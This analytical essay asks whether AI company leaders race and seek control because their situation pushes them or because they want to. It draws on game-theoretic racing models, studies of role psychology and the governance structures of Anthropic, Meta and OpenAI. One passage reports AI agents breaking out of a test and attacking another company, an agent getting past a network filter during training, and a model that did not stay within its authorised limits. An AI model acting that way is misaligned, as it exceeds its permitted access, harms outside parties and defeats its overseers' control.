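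According to Jervis, the strongest cause of the dilemma is the fear of being exploited. In the penalised race, for example, the trust the restrained company needed would fall from 2/3 to 1/2 if it got 1 instead of 0. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could take a relaxed view of trouble on the Continent because it was an island and could wait until an enemy's intentions were clear. Austria had strong powers all around it and could not wait, so it claimed a right to interfere in the affairs of its smaller neighbours. An observer who overlooked this difference in geography might have concluded that the Austrians were simply more domineering.

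AI chiefs seem to see their position as similar to Austria's. The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* reports that Altman told employees about a future in which one firm "melts everyone else's GPUs", the chips that run AI systems. A leader who thinks this could happen to his company will consider it useless or harmful to hold back alone.

A leader may misjudge the danger. Jervis points out that decision makers act on how vulnerable they feel, and that two of them can feel very differently about the same facts. In the 1920s, France saw Germany as a greater threat than Britain did and was willing to give up more for its safety, so it kept a larger army. This makes it harder to sort causes into personal and situational, because the danger may come from the situation while some of the alarm comes from the leader.

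Leaders also find it hard to believe that others could fear them. In 1949, US Secretary of State Dean Acheson told a Senate committee that the new NATO treaty was aimed only at armed aggression, and that any country that objected to it should remember the Biblical line about the guilty fleeing when nobody pursues them. By this reasoning, any Soviet objection proved Soviet guilt. The head of an AI company who knows he is building quickly for the sake of safety can make the same mistake and read a competitor's alarm as a sign of bad intentions.

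A leader who claims to have had no choice may not have considered every option. Jervis quotes a 1903 British army memorandum about railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. It compared the cases where only Britain built one, only Russia did, and both did, and it recommended building. It never mentioned the possibility that neither would build. An assessor can look for the same omission in a company's explanation by asking whether anyone there estimated the value of joint restraint or asked the rival about it.

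*Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* also gives two conditions that make the problem milder: defence is easier than attack, and preparations for defence look different from preparations for attack. AI companies largely fail to meet the second condition. Axios reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos model learned to find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. The same skill can help to repair software or to break into it, so a rival can't tell from such a model what its owner intends.

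The security dilemma shows that an innocent leader could have raced, but an ambitious leader would have raced too, so it doesn't prove that a particular leader acted only out of fear. Jervis thought that the British, who blamed the First World War partly on misunderstandings of this kind, were too ready to treat Hitler as an insecure statesman with limited grievances.

### How many rivals there are and what they know

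Real races have more than two companies, and each can choose how careful to be. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models such a race with five variables.

- *n* is the number of teams.
- *c* is a team's capability, which the model draws at random from between 0 and a maximum, *μ*.
- *μ* also measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. When it is low, a team can gain a lot by cutting corners.
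- *s* is the level of safety that a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- *e* is enmity, or how much a team minds losing. At 0 it does not care who wins, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the technology first, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's system works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*.

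The easiest case to solve is the one in which no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. All the teams then choose the same *s*. Suppose one of them lowers its safety by a tiny amount, *ε*. Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of watching a rival win is worth *s* × *e* to it. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in those cases it has added *ε* to the risk of disaster for nothing. The gain and the loss balance when

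*s* = *μ* / (*e* × *n*)

or at complete safety, if that formula gives more than 1. More teams and more enmity both lower *s*.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. The table applies their formulas to a race with maximum enmity. It sets *μ* to 2, so differences in skill can matter twice as much as dropping every precaution.

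| What each team knows | Risk of disaster with two teams | Risk of disaster with five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

The race is more dangerous when teams know their own or each other's capabilities. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble that it would not have if it thought itself average. When every team's capability is public, the leading team takes precautions only in proportion to its lead over the runner-up, so it takes hardly any if the runner-up is close behind.

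Adding teams nearly always raises the risk, except when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. In that case only weak teams gamble, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one. With *μ* at 5 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to about 1.3%. If the teams know everyone's capability, the same increase raises the risk from about 10% to 22%. AI companies publish test results and can try each other's products, so their situation is probably closer to the second case.

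Lower enmity reduces the risk in every version. With five teams and *μ* at 2, halving the enmity cuts the risk from 60% to 20% when the teams have no information, and from 67% to about 45% when they have full information.

The teams in this model differ only in capability, not in personality. They all want to avoid a disaster, yet they still end up taking large risks. This supports the view that a race can push almost anyone into recklessness. But a leader's personality can affect *e*. A leader who deeply distrusts a rival, as VandeHei says Amodei distrusts Altman, will mind that rival's victory more than someone else in his place might, and will accept more danger to prevent it.

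The result about knowledge is also easy to misapply, because it concerns knowledge of capability, not of safety. Elon Musk proposed in October 2026 that the large American companies should let competitors examine each new model for a week before release, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Brands Sam Altman 'So Deceptive'*. Jervis would expect this to help, since inspection reassures players who would hold back if they knew the others were holding back. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, it could also do harm, because competitors would learn exactly how far behind they were. An inspection that checked a rival's precautions without revealing its capability would avoid the problem, though the two may be hard to separate.

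### What competition does to ordinary people

Both models assume that people respond coolly to the payoffs. Many people suspect that having a rival also makes decent people less decent.

Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023), in *Competition and moral behavior*, tested this with 18,123 people. They invited research teams to design an online experiment on the question, chose 50 of the 95 designs at random, and ran the 45 for which the teams delivered working software. In one experiment, participants reported how many puzzles they had solved and earned £0.10 for each, so they could profit by lying. Those in the competitive version also got a £0.70 bonus if they reported more than another participant. In another, people first did a dull task, with or without a £10 prize for the best of 25, and then decided how much of £0.50 to give to charity.

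On average, competition made behaviour slightly worse, by 0.086 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.027 to 0.144). Researchers usually call an effect of around 0.2 small. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.086 means that a random person from the competitive group would behave worse than a random person from the other group about 52 times in 100.

The results also depended heavily on the design. Four experiments found strong evidence of harm and one found strong evidence of a benefit. Huber and colleagues estimate that a similar new experiment could plausibly find an effect anywhere from −0.48 to +0.31. A single study is therefore weak evidence that competition corrupts people or improves them.

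The participants competed online with strangers for small sums, so the finding is hard to apply to a man who thinks the future of humanity depends on his company. Still, it is evidence that competition alone does not make most people behave badly. An assessor who believes that competition would have pushed anyone into a particular act has to name the payoffs that would have done so.

### How tightly the pressure binds AI companies

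Anthropic used to promise to pause development if it did not have adequate safeguards. It dropped that promise in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

Anthropic's revised promise makes its precautions depend on its lead, much as the leading team's do in the model of Armstrong and colleagues when capabilities are public. The change is therefore good evidence that Anthropic felt pressure from rivals. It is weaker evidence that Anthropic had to give in, because a chief executive who wanted to stay in front for his own reasons would have rewritten the promise in the same way. We could tell the two explanations apart if Anthropic gained a clear lead and then faced a danger it could not control. If it was only responding to rivals, it should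 pause.

Later that year, both companies did hold back, without an agreement between them. After OpenAI's agents broke out of a test in July and attacked the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*. On 31 August, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, an OpenAI agent got past a network filter during training. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI then said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. Reuters relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

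In a strict Prisoner's Dilemma, no company would have done any of this. The pressure may have been weaker than the chiefs had claimed, or the accidents may have changed the payoffs. A company whose systems have just attacked another firm can expect lawsuits, angry customers and attention from the government, so going ahead may have become the worse choice even for a leader who cared only about winning. OpenAI's pauses fit the second explanation well, since they closely followed its accidents.

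The pauses were also limited. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September, between one pause and the next, so it had a new flagship on the market when it shelved the successor. We can infer that the heads of these companies had enough discretion to stop particular projects for weeks and to give up a planned release. Nobody has tested whether they could halt for a year while their rivals carried on, and Anthropic was no longer willing to promise this longer kind of pause. An assessor estimating how many leaders out of ten would have given way should therefore use a different number for each act. Perhaps nine out of ten would refuse to stop indefinitely and alone, but far fewer would be unable to delay a model that had failed their own company's tests.

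Altman's statements since then imply that he has some freedom to decide how fast OpenAI moves. Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026) reports his view that safety, not business pressure, must determine the company's pace. If he holds that view, he can't also say that his rivals set the pace. In November, TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe* reported that OpenAI had ruled out selling shares to the public that year, citing safety, just before Anthropic's own expected listing. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that the company had moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work in about August. On the day that California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the July attack, the company also announced that it was bringing in outside researchers to evaluate its models.

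When asked at the same event whether Anthropic's methods were safe, Altman said he didn't know, and that Anthropic didn't really know what OpenAI was doing either. He called this a "race dynamic in the fog of war". His description fits the race with the penalty better than the race without it. Not knowing what rivals are doing matters a great deal to a leader who would stop if he could see that they had stopped, but not to one who would race whatever they did.

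Several months of talk, including Amodei's September essay, had not removed the uncertainty. Umoh reported that month that Altman had hinted at discussions of collective action among the leading companies. By mid-November, Altman was still only calling for shared standards. Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* quotes him as saying it would be "very bad" if the companies treated the next four years like the last four.

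### When the racers made the race

The obvious reply to a founder who blames the competition is that he started one of the competing companies. Altman came close to saying this about his rivals in a November 2026 interview with the Indian podcaster Raj Shamani. Infobae's *Altman dijo que quienes dejaron OpenAI para crear laboratorios rivales* (2026) gives the fullest account. Shamani asked why the people who began the AI boom had split up, and he named Mira Murati, Ilya Sutskever, Amodei and Musk. Altman named no one in his answer. He said that many people come to trust only themselves to build this technology because the stakes are so high. Shamani then asked whether they had disagreed about method or feared that somebody else would hold the power. Altman thought the two went together, because a person who decides that another man's approach is bad concludes that he can't let that man hold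 power.

If Altman is right, distrust created much of the competition that the founders now describe as an outside force. Each new company also adds a team to the race. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, when teams have no knowledge of capabilities, enmity is at its maximum and *μ* is 2, a third team raises the risk of disaster from zero to 33%, while a fifth raises it from 50% to 60%. By this measure, the people who first made the field crowded did more to create the pressure than those who joined later.

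But Altman was explaining his competitors' conduct by their psychology, which is where observers tend to go wrong, and he has an interest in the answer. Perhaps the people who left had good reason to distrust him in particular. Musk's case fits that explanation better than a general inability to trust. IBTimes UK reports that he called Altman "so deceptive", without giving an example. But in the same conversation he praised the people he had met at Anthropic, a competitor, as "very nice and conscientious", which he would not have done if he trusted only himself.

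A founder could also have been right to add to the race. When Shamani asked Altman why he had thought that starting his own laboratory would reduce the danger, Altman replied that he believed in pluralism. TechRadar's *'We can't get it back'* quotes him as saying that it is "much better for the world" to have several competing efforts. He fears that people will lose control of AI, and also that one person, company or country will become far too powerful. The model of Armstrong and colleagues leaves out the second danger, so it can't show that having fewer companies would be better overall. Altman's defence also applies to Amodei and Musk, whose companies are among the competing efforts.

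One way to decide whether pressure a leader helped create still counts as situational is to ask whether a successor would face it too. If Amodei resigned tomorrow, his successor would face the same competition from OpenAI, Google and the Chinese companies, so the pressure on a decision made today comes from the position, even though Amodei helped create it. To judge the founding of Anthropic, an assessor has to ask what the companies that existed then would have pushed other people in Amodei's position to do, and most people in that position did not found a rival.

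This test is too lenient on a leader who keeps the pressure going. A successor would face the same rivals, but he could stop insulting them and stop opposing rules that would bind everyone. Axios reports that Alex Bores, a New York legislator and critic of the industry, accuses OpenAI of opposing such rules, pointing to its efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for compulsory outside audits in several states. OpenAI may have had reasonable objections to those bills. But suppose that a rival in the penalised race is only 50% confident that a company will hold back, and that an audit would raise this to 70%. That is above the threshold of 2/3, so the rival would stop racing, and the company could then safely stop too. If the company's leader refuses the audit and keeps racing because the rival is racing, he is responding to a pressure that he could have removed.

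## Work out what investors and ownership rules would push any leader to do

Competing with rivals costs more than almost any founder can pay alone, so founders sell part of the company to investors. Those investors want the company to grow fast enough for the next investors to pay a higher price. But their money usually buys votes too, and a founder who sells enough votes can lose his job, so he has reason to protect himself from his investors. An outsider may think he pursues growth because he wants a large company and protects himself because he wants control, although most founders in his position would feel both pressures.

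### How outside money creates both pressures

Suppose a venture fund puts $10 million into each of ten start-ups. Seven fail and two only return the money. For the fund to break even, the last one has to return $80 million, eight times what the fund put into it. The fund's managers don't know in advance which company that will be, so they urge all ten to grow as if each might be the one. A founder who would be happy to double the value of a solid business disappoints such investors. If the company's growth slows, he may also have to sell the next batch of shares at a lower price and give up more of the company to raise the same amount.

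Suppose a founder starts with all the shares, each share carries one vote, and new investors get a fifth of the company in each funding round. The founder has 80% of the votes after one round, 64% after two, 51% after three and 41% after four. After the fourth round, the investors can outvote him if they act together. Growth takes money, so a founder who gives investors the growth they want reaches this point sooner.

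Anthropic's accounts show the pressure to grow. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), the company had revenue of $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and made an operating loss. It had also committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, with $69.8 billion due within twelve months. A year of revenue at the third-quarter rate would be about $68 billion, which would not cover those payments even if Anthropic had no other costs. The $131.8 billion it held in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, plus roughly $105 billion from its November share sales, would cover just over a quarter of its total commitments.

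Amodei and his colleagues signed these contracts, but a successor would inherit them, so the pressure to grow comes with the job.

### What founders give up to stay in charge

In *The throne vs. the kingdom* (2017), Noam Wasserman used data on 6,130 American start-ups to compare founders' control with company value. A founder still being chief executive was associated with a valuation about 17% to 22% lower, and so was a founder still controlling the board. At 20% each, if a company whose founder had given up both were worth $100 million, a similar company whose founder had kept both would be worth $64 million.

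This is a correlation, and some of the causation may run the other way. Investors compete to fund the most promising companies and can insist that a professional manager run them, while the founder of a mediocre company may stay in charge because nobody has offered him much to leave. So Wasserman's figures are an uncertain guide to what any one founder sacrificed.

Still, we learn more about a founder's motives when they knowingly turn down money to keep control than when they merely have control. Nearly everyone will take control if it's free, including people who hardly care about it. But if keeping it costs a third of the company's value, founders who knowingly accept that loss must want something that control brings them more than they want the money.

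Two founders who refuse the same offer to give up control may have different motives. One may enjoy being in command, while the other fears that a hired manager would drop the safety rules or ruin the product. As with any leader who may want power only as a means to an end, the useful test is whether the founder would give it up if the project were safe without him, for example under a binding charter or an independent guardian he trusted.

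### How common unequal votes are

A founder can also avoid losing control through dilution by issuing shares with unequal votes. The company sells ordinary shares to the public while the founders keep a class with extra votes, or it sells the public shares with no votes.

Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, counts how often companies do this when they first sell shares to the public. Lichtenberg cites his figures for 2025, when 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States had more than one class of shares. So did 41% of all newly listed companies, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years.

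These numbers limit how much anyone can infer from unequal votes. Suppose that 5% of technology founders have a strong appetite for power, and that every one of them chooses unequal votes. Since about 48% of companies have such shares, the probability that a founder who uses them has that appetite is at most

0.05 / 0.48

or about 10%. The observation can at most double the initial estimate. If only a tenth of companies had unequal votes, the same calculation would give up to 50%, because the choice would mark a founder out from most of the others.

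Founders routinely secure control of their companies partly because lawyers advise it. A deal lawyer's column, The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026), advises founders to write control into the charter before they sell the first public share. It cites the founders of the internet company Cloudflare, who tried to add such control seven years after listing and ended up in court. A founder with no great love of power may well follow that advice.

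Keeping control may also cost the founders of sought-after companies less than Wasserman's average. Ritter found that shares in technology companies with unequal votes beat comparable shares by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while shares in those with equal votes trailed by 2.4. That could mean controlling founders run companies well, or that buyers demanded a lower price at the start. Anthropic's buyers paid $83 a share, above the advertised range of $70 to $78, knowing that the founders could outvote them. Nobody knows what they would have paid for an equal vote, but there is little sign that the founders gave up much money to keep control.

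The base rate covers unequal voting rights in general. The detailed terms of those rights vary much more, so they are a better place to look for a leader's motive.

### Anthropic's share structure

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. The founders hold their special Class F share through a company called Founder LLC. The share carries 50.1% of general votes but brings them no income, and Anthropic cannot dilute it by issuing more stock. Each founder also owns ordinary shares, which Financial Express puts at about 3.2% of that class after the listing, or 1.6% of all votes. If all seven founders vote together, they have about 61% of the votes.

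According to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*, any four of the seven founders can decide how the special share votes. If there is no majority, the share's votes are split in the same proportions as those of the public's shares, so the ordinary shareholders decide the matter. For example, if one founder has left, the other six split three against three, and 60% of the ordinary votes favour a proposal, then 60% of the special share's votes also go to it.

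A founder can give away 98% of his shares and keep his place in Founder LLC, according to Lichtenberg. But The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* lists several ways to lose that place, including quitting, selling too many shares and being removed for cause. The special share disappears once Founder LLC has had fewer than three founders as members for 90 days. Until then, two people could control the share, since two are a majority of three. The Straits Times, reporting on an earlier copy of the filing, refers to "co-founders or their successors", which could make the arrangement last longer.

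The other special share belongs to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees own no Anthropic stock. It elects four of the seven directors and has no expiry date. The founders' share and the public's shares elect the remaining three, and Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president, hold two of those seats.

### Protection or control

Anthropic justifies the founders' share of the votes by saying that the seven are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". People familiar with the plan gave The Information a more practical reason, which is that the votes would help insulate the founders from outside shareholders (*Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*). In its filing, the company says it chose not to build some commercially attractive products, such as image and video generators, to save computing power for research and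 safety. A shareholder who wanted quick profits might have voted for directors who would build those products.

DT Next's *Corporate experiment* quotes Glenn Davis, who directs the Council of Institutional Investors, as saying that the founders are "accountable to themselves". The council speaks for pension funds and has long opposed such arrangements, but Davis said it would wait and see how this one works.

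Both readings predict a fixed majority of the votes, so the 50.1% can't help to choose between them. Other terms can.

The vote is split among seven people, which counts against the idea that Amodei wanted power for himself. A chief executive who wanted that would have asked for the special share in his own name. Amodei might expect his sister and old colleagues to support him, but he still needs three of them and could lose. The rule for disagreement also fits the protective reading, because it returns the decision to the same shareholders the founders wanted protection from.

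According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, once the founders have gone, the board will divide into three groups that serve staggered three-year terms, so shareholders will need several years to replace all the directors. People who wanted votes only for their own enjoyment would have no obvious reason to arrange a takeover defence that begins after they lose those votes.

The critics can point to the first draft of Anthropic's filing, which had no founders' share, according to the Legal 500's columnist, who compared the successive drafts. The trust already elected most of the board at that stage, so outside investors could not have taken control of the board. Under Delaware law, which governs Anthropic, the board must also approve a merger or a change to the charter before shareholders vote on it. Investors could have rejected such proposals or elected a minority of uncooperative directors,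 but they could not have made the board accept a merger that the trust opposed.

The later addition therefore gives the founders limited protection from investors. It also gives them three board seats that the trust, whose trustees are not investors, can't take away. Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, told DT Next that a board committee controlled by the founders can help overrule one of the trust's four appointments. In his view, the changes "watered down" the trust's authority without fundamentally altering how the company is governed. Daniela Amodei also sits on the nominations committee, which stock exchange rules would normally reserve for independent directors.

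A wish to keep out impatient shareholders doesn't explain why founders would want power over the trust's appointments. They may want control, but they may also be convinced that the seven of them understand the mission better than five part-time trustees, or fear that a future trust will make poor choices or fall into the wrong hands. The test of offering a founder an independent guardian gives a mixed result here, because the founders accepted a guardian with a majority of the board but kept some influence over its choices.

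The seven founders have also pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic shares. At $83 a share, each founder's stake was worth about $20 billion, so each pledge was worth about $16 billion. If they keep these pledges, it will be hard to argue that they founded Anthropic mainly for the money, even though each would still have about $4 billion.

But the pledge isn't evidence of whether the founders want power, because the special share separates votes from wealth. Under ordinary rules, giving away four fifths of their shares would have cut the founders' combined votes from about 22% to less than 5%. With the special share, they can give the money away and keep a majority. This would be ideal both for a founder devoted to the mission and for one who cared about power and had all the money he could use.

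The terms as a whole are moderately good evidence against a plan to put one man in charge. They give little evidence about whether the group wants to protect its mission or believes only its own members can be trusted with it. A serious disagreement between the trust and the founders would be better evidence. If the trust's directors wanted to hold back a profitable model and the founders accepted that, it would be much more likely that the group wants to protect its mission.

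### Meta and OpenAI on the same points

Meta's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, has a simpler form of control. He owns about 13.4% of the company but has 60.6% of the votes, according to CNA's *Why is Meta creating a new class of non-voting shares*.

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, which, like Anthropic, must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. OpenAI announced in *Built to benefit everyone* that a non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, would control the corporation. The foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them, whatever the other shareholders want. Altman did not receive a founder's share with extra votes.

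| | Anthropic | Meta | OpenAI, as reorganised in October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can outvote the chief executive? | Any four of the other founders, or the public if the founders are deadlocked | Nobody | The foundation's directors, who choose the company's board |
| Who can remove him? | The board, most of which the trust elects | Nobody for long, since he can replace the board | The board, all of which the foundation appoints |
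| When does the arrangement end? | The founders' share ends when fewer than three remain; the trust's has no end date | There is no end date | OpenAI announced no end date |

By these tests, Zuckerberg has far more personal power than Amodei or Altman. What he refuses to support also reveals more than how he votes. In October 2026, Meta announced a new class of nonvoting shares. It expected to spend $135 billion to $145 billion on facilities and equipment that year, mostly because of AI, and too much borrowing could have hurt its credit rating. Selling ordinary shares would also have raised the money, but it would have diluted Zuckerberg's voting power, and the directors who negotiated with him reported that he would not support a large sale that did so.

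This is Wasserman's trade-off on a giant scale. Zuckerberg was prepared to deny Meta a source of money to keep his majority. He also refused the directors' proposal that his extra votes end on certain events, including his death, disability or departure. Ending the votes at his death would have taken no power from him while he was alive, so a need for protection from investors doesn't explain this refusal well. However, he may have been rejecting the whole package, since it also covered a large reduction in his stake.

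Some of the pressure on Zuckerberg came from a proposed one-time 5% tax on billionaires' wealth, which Californians were due to vote on that November. Geo News' *Mark Zuckerberg's California wealth tax deal, explained* (2026) estimates his fortune at $225 billion, which implies a bill of about $11 billion. The new shares would let him pay it without giving up votes. But shareholders who have sued to stop the plan estimate that he could immediately sell about $23.8 billion of stock, roughly twice the bill, though the sale would also be taxed.

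The shareholders make harsher claims in their complaint. According to Dina (2026), in *Meta shareholders sue Zuckerberg to block his non-voting share plan*, they allege that Zuckerberg "bullied" the directors and threatened to leave California. They also say he first asked for 20 of the new shares for each existing one, which the directors called excessive, before settling for one. These accusations come from people who want to win a lawsuit. CNA's *Meta pauses Class C share issuance amid shareholder lawsuit* reports that Meta has since agreed to hold the shares back until after a trial that begins in April 2027.

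On paper, OpenAI's chief executive is the easiest of the three to dismiss, but the company's history gives reason to doubt this. Its board fired Altman in November 2023, under an earlier structure he had helped design to prevent investors from dictating to the company. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* describes how Microsoft, venture capitalists and employees with valuable shares then campaigned for his return. He was back in five days, and three of the four directors who had voted to fire him left the board. The 2025 reorganisation may have changed little, because most of the foundation's directors, including Altman, also sat on the company's board.

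Investors may therefore defend a founder who seems likely to make them rich, even against a board with the legal right to remove him. Anthropic's trust could face the same difficulty. NDTV Profit notes that the trust cannot dismiss Amodei directly and would have to act through the directors it elects. Those directors would be removing the head of a company worth more than a trillion dollars, and most of its employees' savings probably depend on the share price.

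Founders who secure voting control also give up an excuse they could have used later. On the day of the listing, Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* quoted Amodei's promise that Anthropic would not "bend to either business or political pressure". He and his colleagues can now outvote every outside shareholder, so they could not plausibly blame a reckless decision on a shareholder revolt. They could still blame computing bills, because suppliers don't need votes to demand payment.

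## Work out what the office would push any holder to do

Even a chief executive with no close rival and a majority of the votes faces other people's firm expectations about how to do the job, and so does a president. Staff bring him decisions, voters blame him for events, and legislators and judges remember what his predecessors got away with. Some of these expectations would push almost anyone in the post to gather more control.

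### What other people expect

According to one theory in *Role Theory*, an encyclopedia article, people conform to a role mainly because others reward and punish them or because they come to accept its expectations as their own.

Suppose a new chief executive pushes for fast growth because her board would otherwise replace her. After five years of giving speeches about growth and hiring people who want it, she may believe that a good company grows. Her conduct looks the same throughout, but in her first year she would have slowed down if the board had lost interest in growth, and in her fifth she would keep pushing for it anyway. An assessor who establishes that she is sincere by then still doesn't know whether she brought the belief to the job or learned it there.

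The sociologist Ralf Dahrendorf graded expectations by how others enforce them. The law enforces the strictest, such as the rule that a company chief must not bribe officials. Colleagues and investors enforce others by shunning or dismissing people, for instance when a chief fails to raise enough money. People earn praise for meeting the mildest expectations, such as accepting an invitation to join a government advisory panel, but suffer little harm if they don't. Leaders under criticism tend to describe the mildest expectations as if they were the strictest. To check how strict an expectation is, an assessor can ask what happened to the last person who didn't meet it.

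Expectations can also clash, which sociologists call role conflict. Anthropic's shareholders expect a return, its trustees expect caution, and the American government expects cooperation. Dario Amodei can't fully satisfy all of them, so his role alone doesn't determine what he does. His choice therefore reveals more about him than it would if they all wanted the same thing. A skilled leader may welcome the conflict, since he can tell each group that the others left him no choice.

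Explaining conduct by a role can be circular. *Role Theory* criticises the inconsistent use of the word "role", which some writers apply to a position, some to the expectations attached to it, and some to the behaviour of the people who hold it. On the last definition, "the role made him do it" means only that he did what such people usually do. The explanation is informative only if the assessor can find evidence of the expectation outside the act itself, for example in a statute, a contract, or complaints about a predecessor who failed to meet it.

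### Workers who became foremen

To get good evidence that a post changes what people believe, researchers have to survey the same people before and after they take it. Seymour Lieberman did this in *The Effects of Changes in Roles on the Attitudes of Role Occupants* (1956). In 1951 he surveyed 2,354 workers at an American maker of home appliances. Over the following months, 23 of the men became foremen and 35 became stewards, who represent the union on the shop floor. Lieberman then surveyed them again, along with similar workers who had not changed roles.

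The new foremen had become more favourable to management and less favourable to the union. The new stewards had become more favourable to the union, but their views had changed less. Lieberman suggested that the men changed because they kept new company, as foremen spend their time with managers, and because they had new duties, which are easier to carry out if one believes in them.

A recession then made it possible to study the reverse change. By 1954, eight of the foremen and 14 of the stewards were ordinary workers again. The former foremen had largely returned to the views they held before promotion, while those who were still foremen had kept their new ones. The former stewards changed less because they had less to lose. Historians can sometimes make a similar comparison with a ruler who held two very different thrones at once, such as Leopold II.

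Eight men is a very small sample, and men may think worse of a company that has just demoted them, whatever their role. Lieberman also measured the men's opinions about a factory, not their desire for control. Even so, initial differences in character between people can't explain why the same men's answers shifted when they were promoted and shifted back when they were demoted.

*The steward*, a later survey of union members and their elected officials, suggests that a role may strengthen one loyalty without weakening another. The officials felt more loyal and more responsible to the union than the members did, but were no less satisfied with their jobs or committed to the company. Unlike Lieberman's study, the survey compared different people, so the officials may have been more loyal to the union before they took office.

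What a company chief or a minister wrote and said before taking the post serves the same purpose as Lieberman's first survey. If a chief executive argued for a single dominant laboratory when he was a researcher, he did not get that view from the job.

### The Stanford prison study as a warning

The far better-known Stanford prison study seems to show the same thing much more dramatically. In 1971 the psychologist Philip Zimbardo and his colleagues advertised for male students to take part in "a psychological study of prison life" at $15 a day. They chose the 24 they judged most stable from 75 applicants and randomly assigned them to be guards or prisoners in a mock prison. They had planned for up to two weeks but stopped after six days, because guards were humiliating prisoners and several prisoners had broken down. Zimbardo concluded that a powerful situation can readily induce good people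 to do evil.

Random assignment rules out the explanation that the guards were crueller men than the prisoners to begin with. It doesn't show that the role of guard was enough to make them cruel, because the researchers gave them more than a role. For *Debunking the Stanford Prison Experiment* (2019), Le Texier used the study's archives and interviews with 15 participants. He found that the researchers had given the guards precise instructions on how to treat the prisoners and had not told them that they were subjects of the experiment too. The researchers had also borrowed much of the design from an exercise students had run three months earlier, and their records were incomplete and biased. Retraction Watch's *Should Zimbardo's Stanford Prison Experiment be retracted?* shows how far the study's reputation has fallen.

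In *Rethinking the Nature of Cruelty*, Haslam, Reicher and Van Bavel argue instead that a role is unlikely to produce cruelty unless leaders persuade people that they belong to a noble cause and that harsh acts are necessary for it. In a recording from the study's archives, the student acting as warden presses a reluctant guard to be tougher, for the sake of what the study could teach the world about prisons. If they are right, an assessor who hears that "the culture of the place" produced an abuse should ask who was encouraging it, because it may well have been the leader whose conduct the culture is supposed to excuse.

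The participants had also chosen to be there. In *Let's Go Directly to Jail!*, a draft of the article published as *Revisiting the Stanford prison experiment* (2007), Carnahan and McFarland tested whether that mattered. They placed nearly the same advertisement in university newspapers in Kentucky and Tennessee, raising the pay to $70 to allow for inflation. In other newspapers, they left out the words "of prison life". After removing applicants with a history of crime, mental illness or repeated antisocial behaviour, they had 30 volunteers for the prison study and 61 for the other.

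The prison volunteers scored higher on aggression, authoritarianism, narcissism, willingness to manipulate others, and the wish for some groups to dominate others. They scored lower on empathy and altruism. To check whether the volunteers were only presenting themselves as suitable for a prison, Carnahan and McFarland asked other students to fill in the questionnaire as if they were applying. Those students' answers did not differ between the two imaginary advertisements.

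The gaps were modest, and the largest, for aggression, was 0.68 of a point on a five-point scale. Using all seven traits, Carnahan and McFarland correctly identified which study 73 of the 91 men (80%) had applied for. But guessing the unspecified study every time would have been right for 67% of them, and the researchers correctly identified only 16 of the 30 prison volunteers.

They also didn't put anybody in a mock prison, so they can't say whether their more empathetic volunteers would have behaved better. The draft adds a small clue about the original participants, who averaged 4.57 on an old test of authoritarianism. The people on whom researchers developed the test averaged 3.78, and a group of San Quentin inmates averaged 4.73. However, Zimbardo's guards scored a little lower than his prisoners.

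In a later exchange with Zimbardo and his colleague Craig Haney, McFarland and Carnahan added that other people also do some of the selecting (*A situation's first powers are attracting volunteers and selecting participants*, 2009). This matters more for high office than for a student experiment, because voters, party bosses or investors choose among people already ambitious enough to compete for the post.

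### Whether the presidency makes every president seek control

Political scientists have argued for decades about how much of a president's conduct comes from the presidency. Richard Neustadt, who had worked for Harry Truman, argued for the importance of the president's skill in *Presidential Power* (1960). He pointed out that a president can order surprisingly little. Other politicians have their own voters and powers, so the president has to persuade them that what he wants is in their interest, and his reputation and popularity help him do this. Truman predicted that Dwight Eisenhower would find this frustrating after the army, because he would give orders and nothing would happen.

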